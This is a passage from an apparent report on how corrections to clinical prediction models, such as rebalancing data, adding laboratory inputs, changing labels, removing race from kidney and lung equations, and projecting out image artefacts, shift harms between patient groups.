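They also balanced the data by discarding healthy patients' images from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common at both. Balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but the two-hospital model then beat the model trained at one hospital in only 33 of them. It also worsened 26 of the 61 combinations in which the extra data had helped, probably because it discarded images. A manufacturer that routinely balances its data as a precaution may therefore lose some of the benefit of the added data.

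These results depend partly on the threshold. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was only 16%, and a threshold much too high for a rare disease would produce figures like that. Lowering the threshold might identify some of the missed patients without any change to the training data.

### Counting rare cases more than once

Developers also rebalance training data by outcome. If only 5% of patients deteriorate, a model can be right 95% of the time by never predicting deterioration. Developers often respond by oversampling, which means copying records of the rare cases until they make up half of the training data. This teaches the model that deterioration is far more common than it is.

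If 5% of patients deteriorate and the developer oversamples them to 50% of the training data, the odds of deterioration rise from 1:19 to 1:1, so each of those patients appears 19 times. In a group of 100 patients with the same measurements, one of whom deteriorates, the true risk is 1%. After oversampling, the training data contain 19 copies of that patient and one of each of the other 99, so the model learns a risk of 19 / (19 + 99), or about 16%.

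| True risk | Risk reported after oversampling from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

An alarm set to sound at 0.6 would now sound at a true risk of about 7%. It would catch more patients who deteriorate, which may look like a successful correction, but the manufacturer could get the same result by keeping the old model and lowering the threshold to 0.07.

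Because oversampling multiplies everyone's odds by 19, dividing them by 19 restores the correct risk. In logistic regression, the weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, and it includes a constant called the intercept. The correction therefore subtracts ln 19, or about 2.94, from the intercept and leaves the other weights alone. In general, the number to subtract is

ln [ (new share / (1 − new share)) / (old share / (1 − old share)) ]

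where the shares are those of the rare cases after and before rebalancing. The developer can also estimate the shift from the original records, by fitting a new intercept while holding the rest of the model fixed.

Real data follow this arithmetic closely. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) built models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using records of 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They rebalanced the training data to 50% in three ways, by copying malignant cases, by discarding benign ones, and by creating artificial cases that lie between two real ones (SMOTE). The formula predicts that the models' log-odds should be too high by 1.44, and the measured errors ranged from 1.32 to 1.50. Without rebalancing, the error was at most 0.06. An error of 1.5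 turns a true risk of 10% into a predicted risk of about 33%, which could send a woman to a specialist cancer centre unnecessarily.

Rebalancing brought no compensating benefit. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it. At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data detected only 31% of malignant tumours, while the rebalanced models detected roughly 70% to 75%. But the original model performed about as well as the rebalanced models when its threshold was lowered to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data.

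In simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed that a new intercept almost always removed the overestimate but could not repair the other damage. Discarding common cases often lowered the AUROC, especially when the outcome was very rare. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, for example, balancing the data this way leaves about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without it. They conclude that rebalancing followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking of patients, which it never did consistently in their tests.

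They tested only logistic regression, so other methods might gain more from rebalancing. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, an article on deaths after heart surgery, summarises later studies in which rebalancing seemed to improve how well some algorithms ranked patients by risk, though the resulting models often predicted too many events.

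### Counting a neglected group more than once

Giving more weight to a group of patients, such as women or people over 80, differs from giving more weight to an outcome. It doesn't have to inflate anyone's predicted risk if the disease is equally common in every group. Its side effects come mainly from the model weights that the groups share.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods of making a chest X-ray model work better for groups defined by age, sex and race. The simplest method copied records from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. Others gave extra weight to the group with the largest errors, or to patients whom a first model had misclassified. None of these did significantly better than simple balancing for the worst-served group.

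Other methods aim for equalised odds, which means the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every group. They add a penalty to the quantity minimised in training, so that training reduces the gap between groups as well as the errors. With no penalty, they are the same as simple balancing. As Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty, the gap closed, but the AUROC fell and calibration got worse in every group, including the one the correction was meant to help. Some loss of calibration was unavoidable, because if a disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can be well calibrated in both groups and also have equal odds. The loss of AUROC in every group was avoidable, and a hospital would have little reason to accept it.

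More data can't help if the labels for the neglected group are wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 reports that a program had labelled "No Finding", meaning a healthy X-ray. The label was correct for only 64.1% of them. It was least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst, and most reliable for those aged 18 to 40. Copying the oldest patients' records would also copy their wrong labels, so relabelling may be the better correction, with side effects of its own.

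Even changing only a model's intercept can improve predictions for one group and worsen them for another. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, while the true risk is 8% for men and 10% for women, and men make up 90% of patients. The overall rate is 8.2%, so recalibration lowers every prediction to 8.2%. The error for men shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, but the predictions for women, which were correct, are now 1.8 points too low.

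Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied such updates over a much longer period. They trained models on surgery from 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then followed the models through ten more years and 1.57 million operations. A monitoring program recalibrated each model whenever its predictions for the whole population drifted, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. No update added new inputs or retrained the model from scratch.

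The updates affected overall performance more than they affected the gaps between men and women or between Black and White patients. When a gap was stable, an update might widen it, narrow it or leave it unchanged, and when a gap was already changing, some updates closed it and others made it worse. Davis and colleagues call changes in these gaps over time "fairness drift". They describe the study as exploratory, and the results for women are uncertain because women had only about 9% of the operations. Still, the study shows that a manufacturer can't assume recalibration is harmless for every group just because it changes little of the model.

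### A new input that only some patients have

Sometimes a model fails because it lacks information that more records of the same kind won't supply. The manufacturer can add the missing input, but some hospital patients will have it and others won't. Doctors order a blood test, for example, when they suspect something, so patients without a result differ from those with one.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, examined how adding data to a model affects patients who lack that data. Using records of 78,475 visits to one American academic hospital, they simulated updates to a model that predicts, three hours after a patient arrives in the emergency department, whether the patient will be admitted. The original model used details from the first assessment, such as age and urgency, and monitor readings such as heart rate. The update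 added up to 25 common laboratory measurements and an indicator, a yes-or-no input that records whether any result was available. About 83% of patients had at least one result by then, and the other 17% are called untested here.

Siddappa and colleagues compared this update with retraining the model on the same new records but with its old inputs. Adding laboratory results raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. Staff might use a list of the 20% of patients at highest risk to decide whom to see first, and this list now included 38.4% of all patients the hospital later admitted, up from 35.9%.

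The list got much worse for untested patients. Plain retraining listed 18.8% of the untested patients who were later admitted, while the update listed only 4.2%. In a typical test set of 23,600 visits, this means 38 of 889 such patients instead of 167. The loss appeared at every list length from 5% to 50% and in every race, age, sex and insurance group. It also appeared with a fixed cut-off, where the update flagged more patients in total but caught only 5.8% of the untested patients who were later admitted.

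By most measures, though, the update improved the model. For each untested patient it dropped from the list who was later admitted, it added about three tested patients who were later admitted. It also made the predicted probabilities of admission more accurate for untested patients. The hospital admitted 22.7% of them, while the retrained model predicted 33.9% and the updated one 26.7%. The old list had included many untested patients partly because the model overestimated their risk. Judging from the published figures, only about 60% of its alerts for untested patients were right, compared with 80% of all its alerts.

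Whether the loss matters therefore depends on what an alert is for. An alert may add little for a patient with laboratory results, because staff have already begun to investigate, but it could be more useful for a patient nobody has examined closely. Siddappa and colleagues raise this possibility but say that testing it would take a study in working hospitals.

The choice of outcome also complicates the result. Staff decide whom to admit, and they may order blood tests because they already expect to admit the patient. The indicator would then reveal the staff's expectation to the model, much as the drug's effects do in Haimerl's alarm. The loss was smaller when the outcome was death or admission to intensive care, which depends more on the patient's condition. A list of the top 5% included 22.7% of the critically ill untested patients, compared with 30.7% after plain retraining. Each test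 set had only about 24 such patients, so the difference is about two people.

### Why patients without new data move

An update can lower the rank of untested patients in two ways. First, tested patients can overtake them. Second, the model can lower untested patients' own scores, because about half of the tested patients were later admitted and the model learns to treat a missing result as a sign of lower risk.

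The second way concerns the order of the untested patients among themselves. Most of the models in the study were linear, which means that the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weights × old inputs) + (weight × indicator) + (weights × laboratory results)

For an untested patient, the indicator and the laboratory results are both zero, so only the first term remains. The difference between two untested patients' scores therefore depends only on the weights of the old inputs. Adding the laboratory results changes these weights during training, because the results now account for some of what the old inputs predicted. For example, older patients have blood tests more often, and some of what age used to predict probably now comes from the results, so the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. That is reasonable for a patient with results, but an untested 80-year-old's score loses part of the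 contribution from age, with no laboratory results to replace it.

Siddappa and colleagues counted pairs of untested patients that the original model had ordered correctly. Plain retraining reversed 4.0% of them and the update reversed 5.7%. The update also corrected some old mistakes, but overall it ranked untested patients slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.729 instead of 0.733.

To separate the causes, they trained versions of the model with only some of the new inputs.

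| Inputs added to the old ones | AUROC | Later-admitted untested patients on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain retraining) | 0.767 | 18.8% |
| Laboratory results and indicator | 0.802 | 4.2% |
| Indicator only | 0.773 | 9.6% |
| Laboratory results only | 0.793 | 11.6% |
| Random numbers for tested patients | 0.765 | 18.7% |

Adding random numbers did no harm, so the loss comes from useful information. The indicator accounts for more of the loss than the laboratory results do, but removing the indicator isn't a reliable remedy because, for death or intensive care, the laboratory results alone produced the full loss and the indicator alone made little difference. In another experiment, adding the text of X-ray reports didn't improve the predictions and caused almost no extra changes in ranking.

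### Results at a second hospital

Siddappa and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 emergency visits to a second American hospital. They wrote down four hypotheses before training any model there, and all four held. The AUROC for admission rose from 0.768 to 0.805, but the list included only 4.9% of the untested patients who were later admitted, compared with 22.6% after plain retraining. The largest relative loss was among Black patients, from 14.9% to 1.6%. Staff had also tested Black patients least often by that point (62%, compared with 69% of White patients), so a model that lowers the scores of untested patients affects them most.

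Decision-tree models, which can treat tested and untested patients separately, showed almost none of the extra reshuffling among untested patients but nearly the same loss of alerts. The loss of alerts therefore seems fairly robust, while the reshuffling may occur mostly in linear models.

The study is a preprint. Nobody used the updated models on patients, so it shows missed alerts but not whether they would have harmed patients. Both hospitals are US academic centres, and at both the useful new input was laboratory results. The original models had less training data than the updates, as would be usual in practice. Siddappa and colleagues didn't test the large neural networks that manufacturers might use to combine several kinds of data. Readers can get the hypotheses only on request, so they can't easily check what was fixed in advance.

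### Remedies for untested patients

Most of the remedies Siddappa and colleagues tried change the model or its scores. The table gives the results for admission at the first hospital.

| Remedy | AUROC | Later-admitted untested patients on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain update) | 0.802 | 4.2% |
| Keep the weights of the old inputs close to those of the retrained model | 0.799 | 6.4% |
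| Freeze the original model and add a separate term for laboratory data | 0.797 | 7.3% |
| Hide the laboratory data of 30% of tested patients during training | 0.797 | 8.4% |
| Reward rank-based compatibility during training | 0.790 | 11.3% |
| Use the original model's score for untested patients | 0.798 | 13.9% |
| Use separate thresholds for tested and untested patients | 0.802 | 18.7% |

Freezing the original model keeps all untested patients in their old order, but it recovered very little because tested patients still moved above them on the list. Rank-based compatibility, which Ötles and colleagues proposed as a measure, has a similar weakness. It rewards the model for keeping pairs of patients in the right order, but a patient's place on the list depends on how many others rank higher.

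Separate thresholds change which patients are listed without changing their scores. Siddappa and colleagues gave untested patients the share of places they had after plain retraining, about 6%, and filled the rest with tested patients. This brought the untested patients' catch rate back to 18.7%. Overall performance fell slightly, with the list catching 38.1% of all later-admitted patients instead of 38.4% and the share of correct alerts falling from 85.8% to 85.0%. At the second hospital, the untested patients' catch rate returned to 22.4%, just below the 22.6% after plain retraining.

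Someone still has to decide how many alerts should go to untested patients. Keeping the old share also keeps any unfairness in how the old model distributed its alerts, and fixing the share for untested patients as a whole doesn't determine which ones get alerts. At the first hospital, the separate thresholds caught 11.7% of later-admitted untested Black patients, far more than the plain update (3.9%) but fewer than plain retraining (14.2%). None of the other 12 groups there had a clear shortfall of this kind.

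## What happens when the prediction target or an input variable is changed?

A manufacturer can also change the label that the model predicts, or remove an input. Researchers have documented three such corrections to widely used calculations. One was to a commercial score that selects patients for extra care. The other two were to estimates of kidney and lung function. These estimates come from regression equations, which are published formulas with a few fitted numbers, not from AI devices. They are included here because researchers have counted the side effects of correcting them.

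### A score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use a risk score to choose who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score in 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

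At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. In a simulation that gave equally sick patients equal priority, the share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

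The error came from the algorithm's label, the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Race was not an input. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients as reasons for this gap. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient, and training it on more records with the same label would make it do so more consistently.

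### What the new label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
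|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way account for a smaller share of total spending, which matters because these programmes exist partly to save money. But they account for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which better care might reduce. A hospital that cares mainly about savings could use avoidable cost as the target and still select about 50% more Black patients than it would using total cost.

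The number of places is limited, so each patient who gains one displaces somebody else. Black patients' share rises from 14.1% to 26.7%, so at least 126 of every 1,000 places pass from White patients to Black patients. If the programme is meant for the sickest people, most of this change is intended, but some of it may not be, because a count of conditions doesn't measure how severe each one is. A patient with one very severe illness could lose a place to someone with four milder ones.

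The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to test a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored records, and the manufacturer planned to include the improvement in a later version. The 84% measures only the change in the gap between Black and White patients, so it doesn't show which patients would lose a place.

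Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the original error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### What the replacement label may get wrong

A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review, warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and access to care as well as disease. Suppose each patient in groups A and B has four chronic conditions, and doctors have recorded 90% of them in group A but only 70% in group B (invented figures). A label that counts recorded conditions would average 3.6 for group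 A and 2.8 for group B, so a model that learned to predict it perfectly would still rank group B too low.

This could well have happened at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Black patients there had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.3 compared with 4.9) and more emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19), so they may have had fewer chances to receive a routine diagnosis. The 84% reduction doesn't show whether this happened, because it counts the same kind of recorded condition. A better check would compare the new scores with blood pressure and laboratory results, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the original score, though it would still miss patients who hadn't been tested.

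Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked whether a developer who has data on cost but not on medical need could predict need better by removing inputs. They showed mathematically that leaving out an input generally helps if, among otherwise similar patients, it raises predicted cost but is associated with lower actual need, or the reverse. Past spending may be such an input, because among patients with the same illnesses it partly reflects how easily they get care.

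Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real records to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 inputs that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Part of the gain may have come from removing race, which the commercial algorithm never used. The researchers also treated recorded conditions as patients' true need, so their comparison can't account for illness that doctors missed.

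A developer can compare the available labels with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applied a measure of label bias to the same three labels and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one. But the comparison can only identify the least biased of the labels tested, and all three depend on contact with the health system.

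### Removing race from the kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Researchers can measure it by giving a person a substance that the kidneys remove and timing how quickly it disappears. This takes too much work for routine care, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter too little. A 2009 equation used creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was Black. For the same creatinine level, age and sex, it gave Black patients a higher estimate, which made their kidneys look healthier.

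In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) developed replacements for equations that include race, on the grounds that race is a social category, not a biological one. They fitted the new creatinine equation to data from 8,254 people, 31.5% of whom were Black, then compared the estimates with measured GFR in 4,050 people from other studies.

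Removing an input doesn't remove the difference it accounted for. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the people in the data are Black, and that among people of the same age, sex and creatinine level, measured GFR averages 66 in Black people and 60 in everyone else. To remove race from the equation, a developer can either drop the race term and leave the rest unchanged, or fit a new equation to everyone.

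| Equation | Estimate for Black people | Error | Estimate for others | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 66 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Race term dropped | 60 | 6 too low | 60 | 0 |
| Refitted without race | 61.8 | 4.2 too low | 61.8 | 1.8 too high |

Refitting spreads the error over both groups, much as one shared weight did in the severity example. The real equation behaves similarly. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the 2021 creatinine equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others, for whom the 2009 equation is more accurate. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, cautions that the new creatinine equation may widen the difference in error between Black and non-Black people.

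Small errors can change a diagnosis near a cut-off. If doctors diagnose kidney disease below 60 and the proportions in the example hold, a Black patient with a measured GFR of 63 now gets an estimate of 59 and may be diagnosed in error. A non-Black patient with a measured GFR of 59 gets an estimate of about 61 and may lose a correct diagnosis. Inker and colleagues calculated that the new creatinine equation would raise the estimated prevalence of chronic kidney disease among Black people and leave it similar or lower among others.

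Supporters of the change accept some loss of accuracy because they think a laboratory shouldn't interpret a blood test by race, and because a falsely high estimate can delay care. A task force set up by two American kidney organisations deliberated for ten months and recommended that every US laboratory adopt the equation immediately (*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*). One of the accuracy measures behind that recommendation was the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. For a measured GFR of 60, any estimate from 42 to 78 would pass, so a whole group's estimates could easily shift by a few points without changing this share much.

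The European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation but doesn't report separate values for Black people, partly because they are a smaller share of Europe's population. This would match the second row of the table in the invented example, where all the error is in Black patients' results.

Adding an informative input seems to work better than only removing one. Cystatin C, like creatinine, is a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both substances, without race, were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. Unlike the new creatinine equation, these didn't raise the estimated prevalence of kidney disease among Black people. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pools several equations based on both substances, reports the same average error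 in each group, 1.8 ml/min per 1.73 m² of body surface, but the estimate for Black participants was imprecise (95% confidence interval −6.1 to 2.6). The combined equations require a second blood test, so they can't help patients who have only a creatinine result.

### Removing race from the lung equations

In spirometry, a lung-function test, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a device that measures the volume of air. To interpret the result, clinicians compare it with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also adjusted the expected volume for race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* describes a traditional reduction of 12% for Black patients. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations had no fixed reduction, but their expected values for African Americans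 were still 10% to 15% lower.

Suppose the expected volume is 3.5 litres for a White patient and 12% less, or 3.08 litres, for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height. A Black patient who breathes out 2.6 litres reaches 84% of the expected value, which is above the usual lower limit of 80%. If a race-neutral equation sets the expected volume at 3.3 litres for everyone, the same breath is 79% of the expected value and counts as impaired. A White patient who breathes out 2.7 litres goes from 77% to 82% and no longer counts as impaired.

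The initiative released race-neutral equations in 2022. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that the American Thoracic Society recommended them in April 2023. The main argument for the change is that adjusting for race doesn't improve predictions of illness, and that low lung function is similarly linked to mortality whatever the patient's race. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were also no better at explaining breathlessness or lung damage on CT scans. If the "healthy" Black people in the reference data had already lost lung function to pollution or poor nutrition, the old equations would have treated that damage as normal. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the new equations identified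 signs of restricted lungs in nearly 40% more Black people, and concluded that the old ones may have hidden real impairments.

Some of the new findings could equally be false alarms. Kidney researchers can compare an estimate with measured GFR, but no measurement can establish what a patient's lung volume ought to be. The evidence from later illness doesn't clearly favour either set of equations. A 2024 projection in the New England Journal of Medicine compared them on outcomes such as wheezing, hospital admission and death. The differences in a statistic equivalent to AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes ranged from −0.008 to 0.011. At a fixed cut-off, the race-neutral equations generally produced both more correct findings and more false alarms among Black participants, and fewer of both among Hispanic and White participants. The change therefore worked much like lowering the threshold for Black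 participants and raising it for the other two groups.

### One score, several decisions

Lung test results affect more than the diagnosis of lung disease. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* lists bone marrow transplants, chemotherapy doses, eligibility for jobs such as firefighting, disability benefits and insurance premiums among the decisions they can affect. Many of the cut-offs for these decisions were set before the race-neutral equations existed. When the percentages change but the cut-offs don't, all these decisions change together.

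To estimate the size of these changes, the 2024 projection applied both sets of equations to a national health survey and scaled the results to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could produce a reliable test. It estimated that 12.5 million people might gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The table shows net changes for Black and White people, and its last column counts everyone whose classification would change in either direction.

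| Result of the test | Black people | White people | Total affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment without blocked airways | +2.34 million | −5.37 million | 9.62 million |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | +428,000 | −1.10 million | 1.66 million |
| Disqualification from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million | 2.28 million |
| Moderate to severe medical impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 | 1.58 million |
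| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion | 413,000 veterans |

The same lower percentage could bring a Black veteran a larger disability payment and prevent a Black applicant from becoming a firefighter. If the purpose was to find lung disease that the old equations had missed, the extra diagnoses are the intended effect. The lost jobs and the missed diagnoses among White and Hispanic patients who are ill are side effects.

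These numbers count possible reclassifications, not actual ones. The firefighting figure, for instance, covers adults who have worked with dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to a fire service. Doctors also use scans and examinations before diagnosing anyone. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the projection's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

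A correction can affect patients whose own scores stay the same. The projection recalculated the US lung-transplant waiting list of 2020, when spirometry still contributed to the priority score of patients with restrictive lung disease. Of the 1,399 candidates, 1,243 would have changed position, 611 of them only because other candidates' scores changed. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average and waited about four fewer days, while White and Hispanic candidates would have moved down about four places and waited about a day longer. The priority score has not used spirometry since a 2021 update, so the same correction would no longer reorder the list.

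Kidney estimates also affect several decisions. A lower estimate can bring a Black patient an earlier diagnosis and place on the transplant list, which supporters of the change wanted. It can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove, or to reject the patient as a living kidney donor. For patients whose estimates rise, the risks are a later diagnosis and too high a dose. Whether a changed dose is safer depends on the patient's true GFR, and the equations are least certain for people unlike those in the original data. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that those data typically left out cancer patients, who often take drugs with a narrow margin between too low a dose and too high a one.

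The care-management score could cause a similar problem if an insurer also used it to set budgets. A version that predicts illness would select patients better but forecast spending worse, and the budgets for Black patients would probably be too high. The insurer would need to keep the old score for its budgets or estimate costs separately.

A manufacturer therefore needs to know every use of a score before it can say whom a correction will harm. It may not know them all, because hospitals, employers and government agencies can each set their own rules for using a published score. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* describes physicians who persuaded the American Medical Association to change its impairment guides. The physicians also warn against relying too heavily on fixed cut-offs, which replacing the equation does not prevent.

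The benefit can be uncertain even within a single decision. In one study, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from Black patients, because the patients' lungs appeared weaker. Some of those patients might avoid a dangerous operation, but others might miss one that could have cured them.

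## What happens when the model's weights or internal signals are edited directly?

A manufacturer can also edit a finished model directly instead of retraining it with new data, labels or inputs. In an image model, it can remove an internal signal, such as one that represents a ruler or a surgical tube. In a language model, it can overwrite a single fact. These edits need far less data and computing than retraining, but they have side effects because the signals and weights involved in the error usually carry other information too.

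### A direction for a chest drain

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. If most X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain, a network can learn to use the drain as a shortcut and miss the condition in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Each layer of the network turns the X-ray into a list of numbers, called its internal signals. If a layer had only two signals, an engineer could plot each X-ray as a point on a graph. X-rays with a drain would tend to lie to one side of those without, and an arrow from the group without a drain to the group with one would be the direction of the drain. The same method works for real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of signals. A direction can combine many signals, so no single signal has to represent the drain.

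Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, turned this into a correction, which they call projective class artifact compensation. An artefact here is anything in the image that the model should ignore. The correction replaces the signals a with

a − v (v·a − v·z)

where v is the artefact's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average of the signals over images without the artefact. The product v·a measures how far an image lies along the artefact's direction. The formula moves every image to the same position along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, so the later layers can't tell whether a drain was there. An engineer can insert this step as an extra layer, or get the same result by changing the weights that read the signals.

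*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) represents rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays as directions of this kind. A direction can also represent an artefact with no fixed place in the image, such as unusual brightness, which nobody could remove by covering part of the image.

### The cost for patients without a drain

Anders and colleagues point out that their method relies on the strong assumption that everything else the network has learned lies at right angles to the direction representing the artefact. If the disease signal lies partly along that direction, the projection removes part of that signal too.

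Suppose a layer has two signals, the drain's direction is (1, 0) and the direction of pneumothorax is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, is 0.6. An untreated patient with a disease signal of strength 10 has the internal signals (6, 8), and the network's disease score is

0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10

If X-rays without a drain average 0 on the first signal, the projection sets that signal to 0 for everyone. The patient's signals become (0, 8), and the score becomes

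0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.4

The patient's score has fallen by 36%, although the X-ray never showed a drain. If the network reports a pneumothorax only when the score is above 7, the correction has made it miss the kind of patient it was meant to help.

In general, the projection removes a share of the disease signal equal to the square of the cosine of the angle between the disease and artefact directions. A cosine of 0.1 means a loss of 1%, 0.3 means 9%, and 0.9 means 81%. When an engineer removes several artefacts whose directions are at right angles to each other, the losses add up, so removing ten artefacts with a cosine of 0.3 each would also remove 90% of the disease signal.

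The projection can also raise scores. If X-rays without a drain averaged 2 on the first signal, the projection would set everyone's first signal to 2. The score of a healthy person with signals (−1, 9) would then rise from 6.6 to 8.4, creating a new false alarm.

### Band-aids in skin photographs

Anders and colleagues tried the method on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images. In these images, colourful band-aids appear only beside harmless moles, so a network trained on them may learn to associate band-aids with harmless lesions. A patient with a melanoma and a band-aid could then go untreated. The researchers' network classified 82% of held-out images correctly.

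To test how much the band-aid mattered, they added its direction to the internal signals of every image. At a late layer, this cut the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection then returned these averages to 0.96 and 0.52.

This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projection removes the same direction that the test added. Anders and colleagues therefore also examined heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the result. In three example photographs, the late-layer projection reduced the influence of the band-aids and increased that of the moles. At an earlier layer, it sometimes reduced the influence of the mole. An engineer has to choose the layer as well as the direction, and a poor choice can remove signs of disease. The averages come mostly from images used to train the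 network, and they don't show how many individual diagnoses changed.

In a second experiment, the correction overshot. In a collection of face photographs, shirt collars were common among men and rare among women, and a network used them to predict sex. After Anders and colleagues added the collar's direction and then projected it out, the average probability of "female" was 0.60, above its original 0.49. They suspect that the direction also contained other features common among the men with collars, such as uncovered ears. A chest drain's direction could easily have the same fault, because patients with a drain also differ from other patients in other ways.

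Another drawback of projection is that it suppresses the shortcut without training the network to make better use of the remaining signs. As an alternative, Anders and colleagues add the artefact to training images of every category, so that it no longer predicts any of them, and then fine-tune the network. In their tests on everyday photographs, this made networks much less sensitive to the artefact, and they did about as well on unaltered images as networks given ordinary fine-tuning. But this method requires training data and new training, so it loses the main advantage of editing.

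### Removing three artefacts at once

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured how much correction harmed predictions on images without artefacts. They trained three standard image networks on ISIC 2019 and projected out the internal signals for band-aids, ink from skin markers and bright reflections. They then tried applying the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the network had given a diagnosis linked to the artefact (for example, "mole" for band-aids) or when a separate detector had found the artefact.

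Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses, first for clean images and then for a test set in which Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every image.

| When the projection applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (original network) | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
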